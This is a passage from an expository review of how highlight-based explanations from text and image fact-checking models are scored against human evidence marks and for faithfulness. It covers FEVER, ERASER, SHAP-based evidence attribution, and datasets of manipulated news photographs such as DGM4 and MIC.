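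Random patches are a weak baseline, though, because real evidence is rarely scattered at random. A shuffled control instead scores the map from one photograph against the marks on another. Any agreement that remains comes from patterns common to the whole dataset, such as subjects placed in the middle. In the eye-tracking data of Bylinskii and colleagues, a flat map had a Pearson correlation of 0 with human gaze, another image's gaze map had 0.20, and a plain central blob had 0.38. Another control keeps the map fixed and moves the human mark, as *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) does with radiologists' boxes.

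Some measures, such as shuffled AUC, have a shuffled control built in. Ordinary AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a place where people looked has a higher saliency than a place picked at random. The central blob scores 0.78, not far below the 0.80 scored by using one person's gaze to predict everyone else's. Shuffled AUC picks the comparison places from where people looked in other images, which are mostly central too, and the blob's score drops to 0.51, where chance is 0.5. Bylinskii and colleagues point out that this also penalises models for reproducing people's real tendency to look at the middle. For fact-checking, the penalty seems worth accepting, because that tendency doesn't help find the evidence in a particular photograph.

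For the ceiling, researchers use the agreement between people. Both ends can go into one formula:

adjusted score = (model's score − chance) / (agreement between people − chance)

If a second annotator's box on the sign has an IoU of 0.60 with the first annotator's, the verifier's adjusted score is (0.32 − 0.04) / (0.60 − 0.04) = 0.50, which is halfway between chance and human agreement.

A model can reach a high percentage of the human ceiling because the ceiling is low. The best model in Das and colleagues' study correlated with people at 0.264, and the best in Christian and colleagues' study at 0.243. But two people's maps correlated at 0.623 in the first study and at 0.272 in one of the second study's tasks, so the first model reached 42% of the human figure and the second 89%. People probably agreed less in the second study because the gaze of single individuals on a fine grid is much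 noisier than the marks people make by uncovering a picture.

In ERASER, a system trained on human marks reached a word-level F1 of 0.812 on FEVER, close to the 0.871 between people, although the human figure comes from only 24 documents. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the same kind of system scored 0.134 while people agreed at 0.617, a gap too large for vague marks to explain.

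"Ceiling" is also a slightly misleading name, because a model can exceed it. One person's gaze is sparse and quirky, so a smooth map of average behaviour often predicts another person's gaze better. Bylinskii and colleagues found that a single viewer's gaze predicted that of the other viewers with a KL divergence of 6.19, far worse than the 2.09 of a flat map.

### Measuring faithfulness

Measures of faithfulness leave the human marks aside. Researchers change the input and run the verifier again, and ERASER's two measures do this by removing the highlight and by removing everything else. Let p(x) be the probability of the original verdict given the whole input x, and r the highlighted part. Then

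- comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)
- sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the verdict weakened when the highlight was removed. Sufficiency measures how much the verdict weakens when only the highlight remains, so, confusingly, a low score is better. In *UNIREX*, Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) trained models to do well on both measures.

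Graded maps again need a cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results, following an earlier proposal for images by Samek and colleagues. Deletion and insertion curves cover the full range of cut-offs. For deletion, the researcher removes patches one by one, starting with the most salient, and plots the probability of the verdict. A faithful map makes the curve drop early, so a small area under it is good. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the patches in the same order, so a large area is good.

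These scores need controls as much as the agreement scores do. Sadanandan and Behzadan measured an insertion area of 0.690 for the saliency maps of a conventional X-ray classifier, only slightly above the 0.666 they got by restoring patches in random order. For tests that hide one region, the natural control is to hide a different region of the same size. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) counts how many correct answers change when the radiologist's box is covered, and subtracts the share that change when a different region is covered. The choice of control region matters. In models that used both image and text, covering a far corner changed about 3% to 10% of answers, while covering an anatomically comparable spot changed about 10% to 15%.

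Highlight size can be misleading here too, because a highlight of the whole photograph has perfect sufficiency. Rathee and colleagues note that the complete input is always a faithful explanation but a useless one.

Incomplete inputs can also distort the score, because a verifier trained on whole photographs may behave oddly when given a grey field with one sign in it. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, found an example in GPT-2, an early language model. When the model was given only the word "the", from somewhere other than the start of a text, its top prediction for the next word was another "the". Further training on texts with random words missing largely fixed this. Without such training, a poor sufficiency score could mean either that the highlight is wrong or that the model handles incomplete inputs badly.

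Agreement with human marks and comprehensiveness, which measures how much the highlighted words matter to the model's verdict, can rank methods differently. On film reviews in ERASER, attention agreed with people better than LIME did, with an AUPRC of 0.417 against 0.280, but LIME had the higher comprehensiveness, 0.187 against 0.129. A developer who chose between them by agreement would have picked attention, even though the words it highlighted mattered less to the verdict.

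The flooded street shows how far apart the two can get. The verifier still relies on dark skies. The numbers below are invented, and the caption stays in place throughout:

| Region of the photograph | Patches | IoU with the human mark | "Refuted" with the region hidden | Comprehensiveness | "Refuted" with only the region visible | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's highlight | 25 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
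| Shop sign, exactly as marked | 16 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Dark sky | 64 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Floodwater | 64 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

With the whole photograph visible, the probability of "refuted" is 0.90. Hiding the sign barely changes it, but hiding the sky lowers it to 0.30. The floodwater is a control for size because it covers as many patches as the sky, and hiding it has almost no effect. A highlight that matched the human mark perfectly would therefore score worst in the table on both measures of faithfulness.

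*Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) recommends using both kinds of test because together they can expose a classifier that has learned something effective but counterintuitive. Their results have to stay separate, however, because a combined score can favor a highlight the model doesn't rely on. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* also gives an overall score, which adds the word-level F1, the IoU-based F1 and comprehensiveness, and subtracts sufficiency. If this score were applied to the photograph, with patches in place of words, a perfect highlight of the sign would get 1 + 1 + 0.01 − 0.78 = 1.23. A highlight of the sky would get 0 + 0 + 0.60 − 0.04 = 0.56, less than half as much, even though the verifier relies on the sky.

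## Words and sentences in text fact-checking

Text fact-checking was the first area with enough evidence chosen by people for a large-scale comparison with what models select. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims to check against Wikipedia. Most earlier collections had at most a few hundred claims, and a larger one gave fact-checkers' reasons in a form that programs could not use. FEVER's evidence consists of whole sentences, which a verifier either selects or does not, so nobody has to decide how much overlap counts as a match.

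### How annotators chose the evidence in FEVER

Annotators wrote the claims by taking a fact from the introduction of a Wikipedia page and often altering it, for example by negating it or swapping one name for another. In a separate step, annotators who knew the page but not the original sentence labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For supported and refuted claims, they also selected the sentences that justified the label. The claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA needs two sentences from different pages, one that places the riots in Los Angeles County and one that calls this county the most populous. About 17% of claims need several sentences together.

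Thorne and colleagues call the selected sentences "necessary" evidence, but their guideline tests whether the sentences are sufficient. Annotators had to ask themselves whether they would have strong reason to believe or reject the claim "if I was given only the selected sentences". Under this strict standard, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because people can hold two citizenships.

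Ordinary annotators' marks are accurate but incomplete. For 1% of the data, expert annotators with no suggested time limit searched Wikipedia for every usable sentence. They selected 95.42% of the sentences that ordinary annotators had chosen (precision), but the ordinary annotators had found only 72.36% of the experts' sentences (recall), which gives an F1 of 0.82. Most of the low-recall cases were claims like "Akshay Kumar is an actor", where the expert added 34 sentences, mostly film credits.

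FEVER's scoring partly allows for such gaps. *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* (2018) describes the FEVER score, which counts an answer as correct only if the verdict is right and the system's sentences, at most five, include every sentence from at least one annotated set that would settle the claim. Extra sentences within the limit do not lower this score, whereas F1 treats them as errors. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) describes how the organisers also had annotators examine new evidence found by the competing systems and used it to extend the test set. The AVerImaTeC organisers did not do this.

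The original paper already showed that a system can give the right verdict without finding the right evidence. Its baseline system gave the right verdict for 50.91% of claims, but both the right verdict and the right evidence for only 31.87%. For more than a third of its correct verdicts, it had not retrieved the evidence the annotators had marked.

FEVER is simpler than everyday fact-checking in one respect, because all its evidence comes from Wikipedia and annotators did not have to weigh one source against another. By contrast, participants in Warren's experiment tried to infer how reliable each source was, even though the researchers had deliberately left out the sources' identities.

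### Testing the human marks on models

In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested human marks for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, as researchers normally test a model's highlights. They used six datasets, covering film reviews, shorter review snippets, personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, reading comprehension, logical relations between sentences (E-SNLI), and FEVER. In their version of FEVER, the average text has 321 words, of which people marked 54. The models ranged from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a transformer that was then close to the state of the art.

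The words people marked did not reliably do well. In five of the six datasets, they were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for logistic regression or a random forest. When Carton and colleagues removed the marked words, the probability RoBERTa assigned to its original answer fell by an average of 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the dataset.

The causes are very different across four of their examples. Carton and colleagues define both scores so that 1 is best, whereas in ERASER a lower sufficiency score is better.

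| Text | What people marked | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER: the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997 | The sentence with the date, which calls the album "It" | 0.005 | 0.224 |
| E-SNLI: a man "sits" on a couch, against the claim that he is "laying down" on it | "sits" and "laying" | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| Wikipedia comment with two insults | One insult | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| Harmless Wikipedia comment | Nothing | 0.971 | 0.0 |

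In the first example, nobody marked the preceding sentence, which contains the title. The model became much less confident in its verdict when it had only the marked sentence and the claim. Carton and colleagues count this as a human failure, which seems harsh because FEVER's annotators could use the page title to work out what a pronoun referred to, and the interface did not record when they did. The annotator may have had complete evidence, even though part of it is missing from the dataset.

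A person would point to the words "sits" and "laying". Without them, the model no longer reached its verdict, but the two words alone were not enough to produce it. Carton and colleagues think this is because the model had not learned that someone who is sitting is not lying down.

Removing one of the two insults leaves the other, so the model still detects an attack even though the marked insult is good evidence. The same would happen in the Akshay Kumar example if a researcher removed the annotated sentence and left 34 others.

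The harmless comment has the opposite problem, an undeservedly high score. Its sufficiency is nearly perfect only because the model answers "no attack" even when the input is empty. Carton and colleagues therefore compare each score with the model's output on an empty input:

normalised sufficiency = 1 − [p(full text) − p(marked words)] / [p(full text) − p(nothing)]

Suppose a verifier gives "supported" a probability of 0.90 with the full text, 0.75 with only the marked words and 0.70 with nothing. The ordinary sufficiency is 0.85, but the normalised sufficiency is only 0.25, because the marked words raise the probability by a quarter as much as the full text does. If the probability with nothing were 0.30, the normalised sufficiency would be 0.75.

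On FEVER, this normalisation evened out the comprehensiveness scores for "supports" and "refutes". Before it, removing the human evidence had seemed to matter more for "refutes", as if people had marked refuting evidence more completely. The difference had therefore come from the model's bias towards "supports", not from how people had marked the evidence.

The model's training also affects the scores. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but its scores for the human marks kept changing, and sufficiency on FEVER moved a good deal. Carton and colleagues then compared three arrangements:

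- train and test on the full text;
- train on the full text and test on the marked words only;
- train and test on the marked words only.

The usual test of sufficiency corresponds to the second arrangement, in which the model has not seen fragments before. Accuracy was higher in the third arrangement than in the second on four of the six datasets, and significantly so on E-SNLI, the source of the "sits" example. On three of those four, it also exceeded the accuracy with full text. Some of the apparent insufficiency therefore came from the model's unfamiliarity with short inputs. The human marks in FEVER were good when judged by accuracy instead of probability.

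However, retraining a model on the marked words shows what those words could support, which Carton and colleagues call potential fidelity. It does not show what the original verifier used to reach its verdict, which an auditor needs to know.

Human marks can thus score poorly on faithfulness because context is missing, because the same evidence appears elsewhere in the text, or because the model is biased, poorly trained or not trained on fragments. None of these makes the marked sentence bad evidence. People marked what justifies the verdict, while the test measures what affects one particular model's prediction. Both can be right, which is a good reason not to judge either by the other.

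### Scoring whole pieces of evidence

A verifier usually receives several passages that a search program has found, many of them irrelevant. For a user, the practical question is often which passages mattered, not which words. Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, adapted LIME and SHAP to answer it. They treated each sentence, table cell or question-and-answer pair as a single feature. The method

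1. draws many subsets of the evidence;
2. gives each subset to the verifier with the unchanged claim and records the output;
3. estimates a contribution for each piece, plus an intercept for whatever the pieces do not explain.

The contributions and the intercept add up approximately to the verifier's output. Suppose the verifier gives the Rodney King claim a probability of 0.40 with no evidence and 0.95 with both sentences. SHAP would divide the difference of 0.55 between the sentences, and the intercept would be the remaining 0.40. Bussotti and colleagues warn against attributing the intercept only to the claim, since it also reflects the verifier's default tendencies.

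They tested five verifiers on four datasets. One of these, FEVEROUS, is a harder successor to FEVER that includes tables. They used it both with and without the "not enough information" verdict, making five test settings. They trained two of the verifiers themselves: RoBERTa, which has no built-in explanation, and GFCE, which learns to give verdicts and label evidence together. The other three were the language models Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now superseded, which listed the evidence they had used.

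To compare the explanations with human marks, Bussotti and colleagues labelled each piece of evidence "useful" or "noise". LIME and SHAP required a cut-off, so for each dataset, verifier and method they chose the one that best matched the human labels on 100 training claims. They reported accuracy and a separate F1 for each label. SHAP scored higher than LIME in 62% of comparisons on accuracy, 69% on F1 for useful evidence and 54% on F1 for noise.

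LIME or SHAP matched the human labels better than GFCE's own explainer did in 13 of 15 comparisons. The figures below come from an earlier version of the study in Bussotti Pitollet's doctoral thesis, *Improving Trust in Fact-Checking Systems with Synthetic Training Data and Explanations* (2024). That version covers three of the five verifiers. Each cell gives accuracy, then F1 for useful evidence.

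| Dataset | GFCE's own labels | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS, two verdicts | 0.78, 0.31 | 0.56, 0.27 | 0.83, 0.40 |
| FEVEROUS, three verdicts | 0.79, 0.33 | 0.80, 0.36 | 0.82, 0.34 |
| SciFact, scientific claims | 0.38, 0.20 | 0.66, 0.21 | 0.58, 0.20 |
| FM2, claims from a game | 0.60, 0.32 | 0.87, 0.09 | 0.83, 0.20 |
| AVeriTeC, real-world claims | 0.37, 0.49 | 0.70, 0.48 | 0.69, 0.44 |

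The count of 13 uses the better of SHAP and LIME in each comparison. With the thesis figures, SHAP alone beats GFCE's explainer in 9 of the 15 comparisons, and LIME alone does so in 12. The two comparisons that both methods lose are on useful evidence, which is the harder and more important label.

Accuracy is a weak measure here, as it is for small marks on a photograph, because most of the evidence is noise. In FM2, players write each claim from one or two of ten sentences, so calling every sentence noise would be right 80% to 90% of the time. SHAP and LIME had accuracies between 0.83 and 0.88 on this dataset across the three verifiers in the thesis. Bussotti and colleagues conclude that verifiers are fairly good at filtering out irrelevant material, but a high score for noise only weakly supports this. Their baseline, which ranks evidence by the words it shares with the claim and doesn't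 use a verifier, was in several cases about as accurate as the more sophisticated methods. It did much worse on useful evidence in four of the five test settings.

### When the verdict does not respond

Bussotti and colleagues limit their conclusion to verifiers that are "amenable to perturbation-based analysis", partly for practical reasons. Each explanation took 500 samples for the smaller models and 100 for Llama, and the cost ruled out GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude. The comparison with LIME and SHAP therefore covers three of the five systems, and Bussotti and colleagues treat the Llama results as qualitative.

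The verdict also has to change when the evidence changes, and GFCE's verdicts barely did. Even the most influential piece of evidence contributed at most about 0.2 on average to a verdict of "supports" or "refutes". RoBERTa's verdicts on AVeriTeC came mostly from the intercept. On FEVEROUS with two verdicts, RoBERTa relied on evidence when it predicted "refutes" but hardly at all when it predicted "supports", perhaps because it predicted "supports" whenever it detected nothing that refuted the claim. If so, there would be no supporting sentence to highlight.

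A user might not notice any of this from the highlights. Each verifier has its own cut-off, so evidence can count as useful even when its contribution is tiny. Showing the size of the contributions and the intercept next to any highlighted sentence would help.

A better match with human labels also does not make LIME or SHAP more faithful than the built-in explainer. The reason to think they are faithful is that they measure changes in the verifier's output.

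### Training attention to find the evidence

Bussotti and Papotti (2025), in *Refining Attention for Explainable and Noise-Robust Fact-Checking with Transformers*, tried to build evidence selection into the verifier. In every layer and attention head, their system, ATTUN, averages the attention weights between a piece of evidence and either the claim or the whole input, then divides the average by a reference value computed in the same way for the claim. A transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads would give 144 numbers for each piece of evidence. A linear classifier turns these numbers into a usefulness score.

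The classifier trains together with the verifier on

total loss = verdict loss + γ × evidence loss

where the evidence loss measures errors against the human labels and γ sets how much they count. The evidence loss also adjusts the parameters that produce the attention, so training pushes the weights towards a pattern from which the classifier can recover the human choice. Bussotti and Papotti compared this with SHAP and with a version that trains the verifier first and the evidence classifier separately. These are the results for RoBERTa:

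| Dataset | F1 useful: SHAP | F1 useful: trained separately | F1 useful: ATTUN | Verdict accuracy without and with ATTUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.60, 0.68 |
| SciFact | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.67, 0.79 |
| FM2 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.86, 0.86 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.79, 0.83 |

The gain over SHAP is unsurprising because ATTUN learned from human labels throughout training, while SHAP used them only to set a cut-off. The comparison between joint and separate training is more informative. On FEVEROUS, joint training doubled the agreement with human marks and improved the verdicts.

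Bussotti and Papotti argue that training a verifier to label evidence as well discourages shortcuts, because a verifier relying on spurious signals would struggle to label evidence. That may explain the better verdicts, but the network could also learn to recognise evidence with some attention heads and reach the verdict with others. On AVeriTeC, Phi-4 mini, a small language model, reached an F1 for useful evidence of 0.77 with ATTUN and 0.26 with separate training, while its verdict accuracy was 0.78 with both.

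On AVeriTeC, the separately trained version seems to use the RoBERTa verifier from the thesis, since all the reported scores are identical. Most of that verifier's output came from the intercept, not from individual pieces of evidence, yet a classifier using its attention matched the human labels with an F1 of 0.80. The attention evidently contained information about which evidence people would find useful, although that evidence had little effect on the verdict. This is close to the flooded-street problem, but in a real text verifier.

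Bussotti and Papotti describe ATTUN's explanations as more faithful, but F1 for useful evidence measures only plausibility.

### From sentences to image regions

Much of this carries over to images. The verifier's output for the caption alone is the equivalent of the intercept. If "refuted" stays at 0.85 without the flooded-street photograph, no region of the picture contributed much to the verdict. If it drops to 0.10, the photograph matters, but the test does not show whether the sign or the sky caused the drop. Redundant evidence causes the same problem as in text, as with the sign and the number plates.

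Photographs have no natural equivalent of the words and sentences that serve as units of evidence in text fact-checking. A Wikipedia page is already divided into sentences, so two annotators who choose the same sentence have chosen exactly the same evidence. In a photograph, two annotators can box the same sign and still disagree about its edges, and a grid of patches may cut the sign in half.

The choice of units also determines how much testing is feasible. The examples in the thesis had at most ten pieces of evidence, so there were at most 1,024 possible subsets, and 500 samples can cover nearly half of them. A photograph with 256 patches has about 10⁷⁷ subsets. Researchers can group the patches into a few segments, such as sky, water and shopfronts, but the grouping affects the result. If a sign and the wall around it form one segment, testing that segment can't separate their effects.

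Removing a sentence usually leaves readable text, though occasionally a pronoun loses its referent. Covering part of a photograph, however, gives the verifier an unfamiliar kind of input. Training on partly covered images would help, but it would produce a different verifier, as with Carton and colleagues' retrained models.

The evidence in some image fact-checks is already divided into separate items, such as photographs and web pages. A researcher can leave out one item at a time, as Bussotti and colleagues did with sentences. This can identify which photograph changed the verdict, but not which part of it mattered.

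## Altered news photographs and captions

To test highlights within a single photograph, researchers need many pictures with marked regions, but people have marked very few. Much of the work on news photographs avoids this problem by altering genuine pictures and recording what changed.

### Early systems for misleading posts

Journalists coined the word "fauxtography" for images manipulated to give a questionable or false impression of an event. Akhtar and colleagues list an early attempt to explain such posts, which Kou and colleagues made in 2020 with a dataset of 263 posts from Twitter and Reddit. Systems of this kind turn a post into a graph, with people and objects as points and the relations between them as links. The model learns to detect conflicting links, and the points and links it highlights serve as the explanation.

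Such explanations are hard to score because there is little to compare them with. *What and Why?*, another paper on explaining misleading photographs, notes that the "guilty" part of a post could be any of its components or the association between them, and that detailed labels are slow and expensive to collect.

Volkova, Ayton and colleagues (2019) used far more data but no marks in *Explaining Multimodal Deceptive News Prediction Models*. They trained networks on up to half a million retweets with images to classify each as verified news or a type of deceptive news, such as clickbait or disinformation. To explain the results, they collected the pictures that the image-only network had classified correctly with the most confidence, and described what each group had in common. Clickbait pictures were head shots of politicians or celebrities. Conspiracy pictures were often graphs and charts,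 and some disinformation pictures had white text laid over them.

Volkova and colleagues judged these explanations by looking through the pictures. Having people mark the evidence would not have helped much, because each label was based on the news account, not the tweet. A true tweet from a disinformation account is labeled disinformation, even though no region or phrase in it is evidence that it is false. The collections suggest that a network trained on such labels can learn cues like white lettering. These may well predict disinformation, but they have no bearing on whether a particular claim is true, just like the dark sky over the flooded street.

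### Planting the evidence

Shao, Wu and Liu (2023) built a dataset called DGM4 for *Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation*. They took captioned news photographs of people from the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post, then used programs to alter the photograph, the caption or both. The dataset has 230,000 image-text pairs, of which 77,426 are original and 152,574 altered.

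| Edit | What the program does | Number | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face swap | Replaces the largest face with a random celebrity's | 66,722 | Box around the face |
| Face edit | Reverses the main person's expression, for example from smiling to angry | 56,411 | Box around the face |
| Caption swap | Substitutes a caption that names the same person but has a different meaning | 43,546 | Label for each word |
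| Caption edit | Replaces emotional words with opposite ones | 18,588 | Label for each word |

The numbers add up to more than 152,574 because 32,693 pairs have an altered photograph and an altered caption.

Shao and colleagues call their boxes and labels ground truth, meaning the correct answer for scoring a model. The boxes and labels record how each pair was edited; nobody looked at the finished pairs and marked what seemed wrong. For a face swap, the program saved the box that a face detector had drawn.

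Such a record includes every planted edit, whereas FEVER's ordinary annotators missed more than a quarter of the sentences that experts found. It also avoids disagreement between annotators. But it can be wrong if the editing program failed to make the intended change, so *XPlainVerse*, a benchmark of a million real and manipulated images, includes a filter that checks whether each edit succeeded.

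### When a person would mark something else

The record and a person's judgement differ most when the edit is convincing. Suppose a program puts a stranger's face on a junior minister. The record has a box around the face, but a reader who has never seen the minister will find nothing to mark. For that reader, the decisive evidence would be another photograph of the minister, which is not in the post.

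A person may easily see that an altered caption conflicts with its photograph, but the record of the edit leaves out half of the evidence. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, the program put the word "mourn" into the caption of a photograph with a smiling face. A reader would point to both the word and the smile, but the record of a caption edit covers only words and has no box for the smile.

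The recorded alteration can also cover more than the evidence a person finds decisive. When a program turns a smile into a scowl, the record is a box around the whole face, while a person might mark only the mouth. A swapped caption can have many altered words, only one or two of which conflict with the picture.

Some edits don't make the caption false. For example, suppose someone edits a photograph captioned "Finance minister presents the budget" to make the minister scowl. DGM4 labels this pair as fake, which is right if the question is whether someone tampered with it, but a fact-checker judging only the caption would call it true.

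### A verdict, a box and word labels from one network

Shao and colleagues trained a network called HAMMER on DGM4. It gives its answers through separate output heads, which are small networks at the end of a larger one:

1. One encoder turns the photograph into a representation of each patch, and another does the same for each word of the caption.
2. The patches take in information from the caption through attention. A summary of the patches goes to the box head, which outputs the coordinates of a box.
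3. In a separate set of layers, the words take in information from the photograph. The word head then labels each word as altered or unaltered.
4. A summary from these same layers goes to the verdict head, which outputs "real" or "fake", and to a head that names the type of edit.

Training minimises the sum

total loss = verdict loss + edit-type loss + box loss + word loss + contrast loss

where the contrast loss pulls together the representations of a genuine photograph and its caption, and pushes altered pairs apart. The verdict head never receives the box. The two calculations share the encoders and then separate.

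Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Potential of Consistency Learning*, improved on HAMMER with a system called CSCL. It compares the patches of a photograph with one another to find those that seem to come from a different source, and does the same for words. It also compares each word with a summary of the whole picture:

consistency score = (1 + cosine similarity between word and picture) / 2

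Training pushes this score towards 1 for original words and 0 for altered ones, and CSCL uses a cut-off of 0.5 to tell them apart. The words therefore don't need a head of their own. These are the scores of both systems, and of an adapted version of CLIP, a general model for matching images and text, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| System | Verdict accuracy | Mean IoU of boxes | Word F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
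| CLIP, adapted by Shao and colleagues | 76.40 | 49.51 | 32.03 |
| HAMMER, 2023 | 86.39 | 76.45 | 71.35 |
| CSCL, 2025 | 90.32 | 84.07 | 76.62 |

Much of CSCL's gain came from a stronger pretrained network. When Li and colleagues built CSCL on the kind of network that HAMMER uses, its IoU was 79.05 and its word F1 was 72.86. CSCL's word labels come from an explicit comparison with the picture, but that comparison doesn't explain the verdict, which comes from an earlier stage of the network.

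Models may also be able to get high IoU scores without finding edits. Face swaps in DGM4 always affect the largest face, and face edits affect the main person's face. A program that boxed the largest face in every picture would therefore match the recorded location of the edit in most of the edited photographs without detecting any manipulation, much as highlighting the centre can score well on other datasets. The tables in the two papers do not include results for this method, so it is hard to say how much of the 84.07 comes from detecting edits.

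### Removing the box training

Shao and colleagues also retrained HAMMER with parts of the total loss left out:

| Left out of training | Verdict accuracy | Mean IoU of boxes | Word F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.39 | 76.45 | 71.35 |
| Boxes | 86.28 | 4.69 | 71.34 |
| Word labels | 86.15 | 76.51 | 22.53 |
| Edit types | 84.39 | 74.05 | 70.37 |
| Everything except the verdict | 83.81 | 4.81 | 26.53 |

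Without box training, the IoU fell from 76.45 to 4.69, but verdict accuracy fell by only 0.11 points, or about one pair in 900. Leaving out the word labels had a similar effect on word F1. (An untrained word head still gets 22.53, because labelling many words more or less at random catches some of the altered ones.)

Shao and colleagues conclude that learning to locate edits also improves the verdict. The extra tasks together add 2.58 points of accuracy, but most of this gain seems to come from naming the type of edit, since removing that task alone lowers accuracy by 2.00 points.

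When HAMMER calls a pair fake and boxes the face, the face isn't necessarily the reason for the verdict, though users will naturally assume it is. The box is a second prediction about the photograph, made alongside the verdict, and HAMMER can draw good boxes because it trained on recorded ones. The retrained network reaches verdicts with almost the same accuracy, but its boxes are worthless.

The verdict probably depends on the altered face, and the 4.69 is not evidence against this. When training leaves out the box loss, nothing teaches the box head what to output, so its coordinates carry no information about the rest of the network. The encoders may still represent the face in detail. On the part of the data used to test photographs separately, a version of HAMMER that received no captions gave the right verdict 86.13% of the time, against 86.80% for the full version. The altered face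 is the obvious thing for it to detect, though the editing software could leave traces elsewhere in the picture.

The similar accuracy also doesn't show that box training left the reasons for the verdict unchanged. Two networks can both be right 86% of the time while making mistakes on different pairs, or reach the same verdicts in different ways. To test whether the reasons changed, a researcher would have to cover the face or restore the original, and record whether the verdict changes.

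Shao and colleagues did not report such a test, but they did look at Grad-CAM heatmaps for altered captions. For the word "mourn", the heatmap highlighted the smiling face. For a swapped caption, it highlighted surroundings that show the person giving a speech. Shao and colleagues consider this proof that HAMMER captures conflicts between pictures and text. The heatmaps do cover what a person might point to, but these are two selected examples, and they concern the word labels, not the verdict. The "mourn" example also shows a limit of the edit record. For a caption edit, the record covers only words, so it would give no credit for highlighting the smile.

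A system can also learn to locate edits without being trained on boxes that mark them. Xiangyang Luo and co-authors (2026) describe CIEC, which trains only on labels for whole images and sentences because more detailed labels cost so much. CIEC receives no recorded boxes during training, so the locations it predicts cannot be copies of them. These locations might therefore be closer to what determines its verdicts, but confirming this would need the same kind of test.

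### Pairs of pictures and a test of cause

*MIC* (Zeng, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026) provides better material for such a test. Its dataset has 4,406 claims, all captions from the New York Times, each with two pictures. One is the original photograph, which is consistent with the claim, and the other is a copy in which an image generator has changed one detail to make it conflict with the claim. In a photograph of a protest near the Red Fort in New Delhi, the generator translated an English placard into German. In one of a snowstorm in Brooklyn, it replaced a parking sign with a transit sign from Mexico City. Other edits change flags, clothing, buildings or plants.

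Unlike many of the edits in DGM4, these edits are supposed to contradict the claim. Two annotators checked the test set, judging whether each picture looked realistic, whether the edit had worked, and whether the explanation of the conflict was factually correct. They approved 1,401 of 1,533 candidates. This makes the record much closer to a human judgement, although the annotators were confirming proposed evidence and might have chosen something else themselves.

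The evidence in this dataset is a written description of the changed detail rather than a box. Zeng and colleagues trained a model, also called MIC, to produce a verdict, the type of conflict, a description of the visual evidence and an explanation. Its average F1 for the two verdicts, out of 100, was 94.88 when the edits introduced things that were in its training data, such as a particular flag, and 90.26 when they introduced things that were not. The similarity between its descriptions and the reference descriptions fell further, from 83.04 to 72.09.

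A model's verdicts can even get worse while its explanations improve. After training on example answers, the model scored 90.21 for verdicts and 78.98 for the similarity of its explanations. Zeng and colleagues then tried DPO, which trains a model to prefer better answers over worse ones. The similarity score rose to 83.91, but the verdict score fell to 75.08. This may be because they measured similarity only on edited pictures, and a model that called too many pictures inconsistent would write explanations for more of the edited ones.

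Pairs like these allow a causal test because the claim stays the same. If the verdict changes from "consistent" to "inconsistent", some difference between the two pictures must have caused it. The researcher also doesn't have to damage the picture by covering part of it with a grey patch. However, the two pictures may differ in more than the edited detail. A generator can leave faint traces across the whole picture, and a verifier might respond to those while its highlight, trained on the records, falls on the detail.

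Mixing the two pictures would separate these possibilities. Suppose this time that the flooded street really is in Porto and has a Portuguese shop sign, which a generator replaces with an Italian one. Two verifiers both highlight the sign in the edited copy. These are their invented probabilities of "inconsistent":

| Sign | Rest of the picture | Verifier that relies on the sign | Verifier that relies on the generator's traces |
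|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Edited | Edited | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Edited | Original | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Original | Edited | 0.08 | 0.90 |

The two verifiers look identical when tested on only the original photograph and the edited copy. The mixed pictures show that the highlight is faithful for only one of them. Pasting can leave visible seams, so the researcher should also swap a different region of the same size as a control.

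Zeng and colleagues did not run a test of this kind. In their tests, removing the claim lowered MIC's scores, and replacing the picture with a black one lowered them more. These results show that the model uses both the claim and the picture, but not which part of the picture it uses.

Another test checked whether MIC only detects that a picture is artificial. For 200 claims, a generator produced a consistent picture as well as an inconsistent one, for example by adding a pickup truck to a scene in Texas. MIC's verdict score was 84.93, so it does not rely only on signs of generation. The score is lower than in the main test, possibly because MIC had not trained on pictures from this generator. None of these tests hides or restores just the detail that the model cites.

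Zeng and colleagues examined 30 of MIC's failures by hand. In five, the model cited something that was not in the picture. One picture showed Manara Square in Ramallah, where the generator had changed Arabic shop signs to Urdu script. MIC correctly called it inconsistent, but cited a Dell shop sign that does not exist. It may have misread one of the altered signs, or something else may have produced the verdict.

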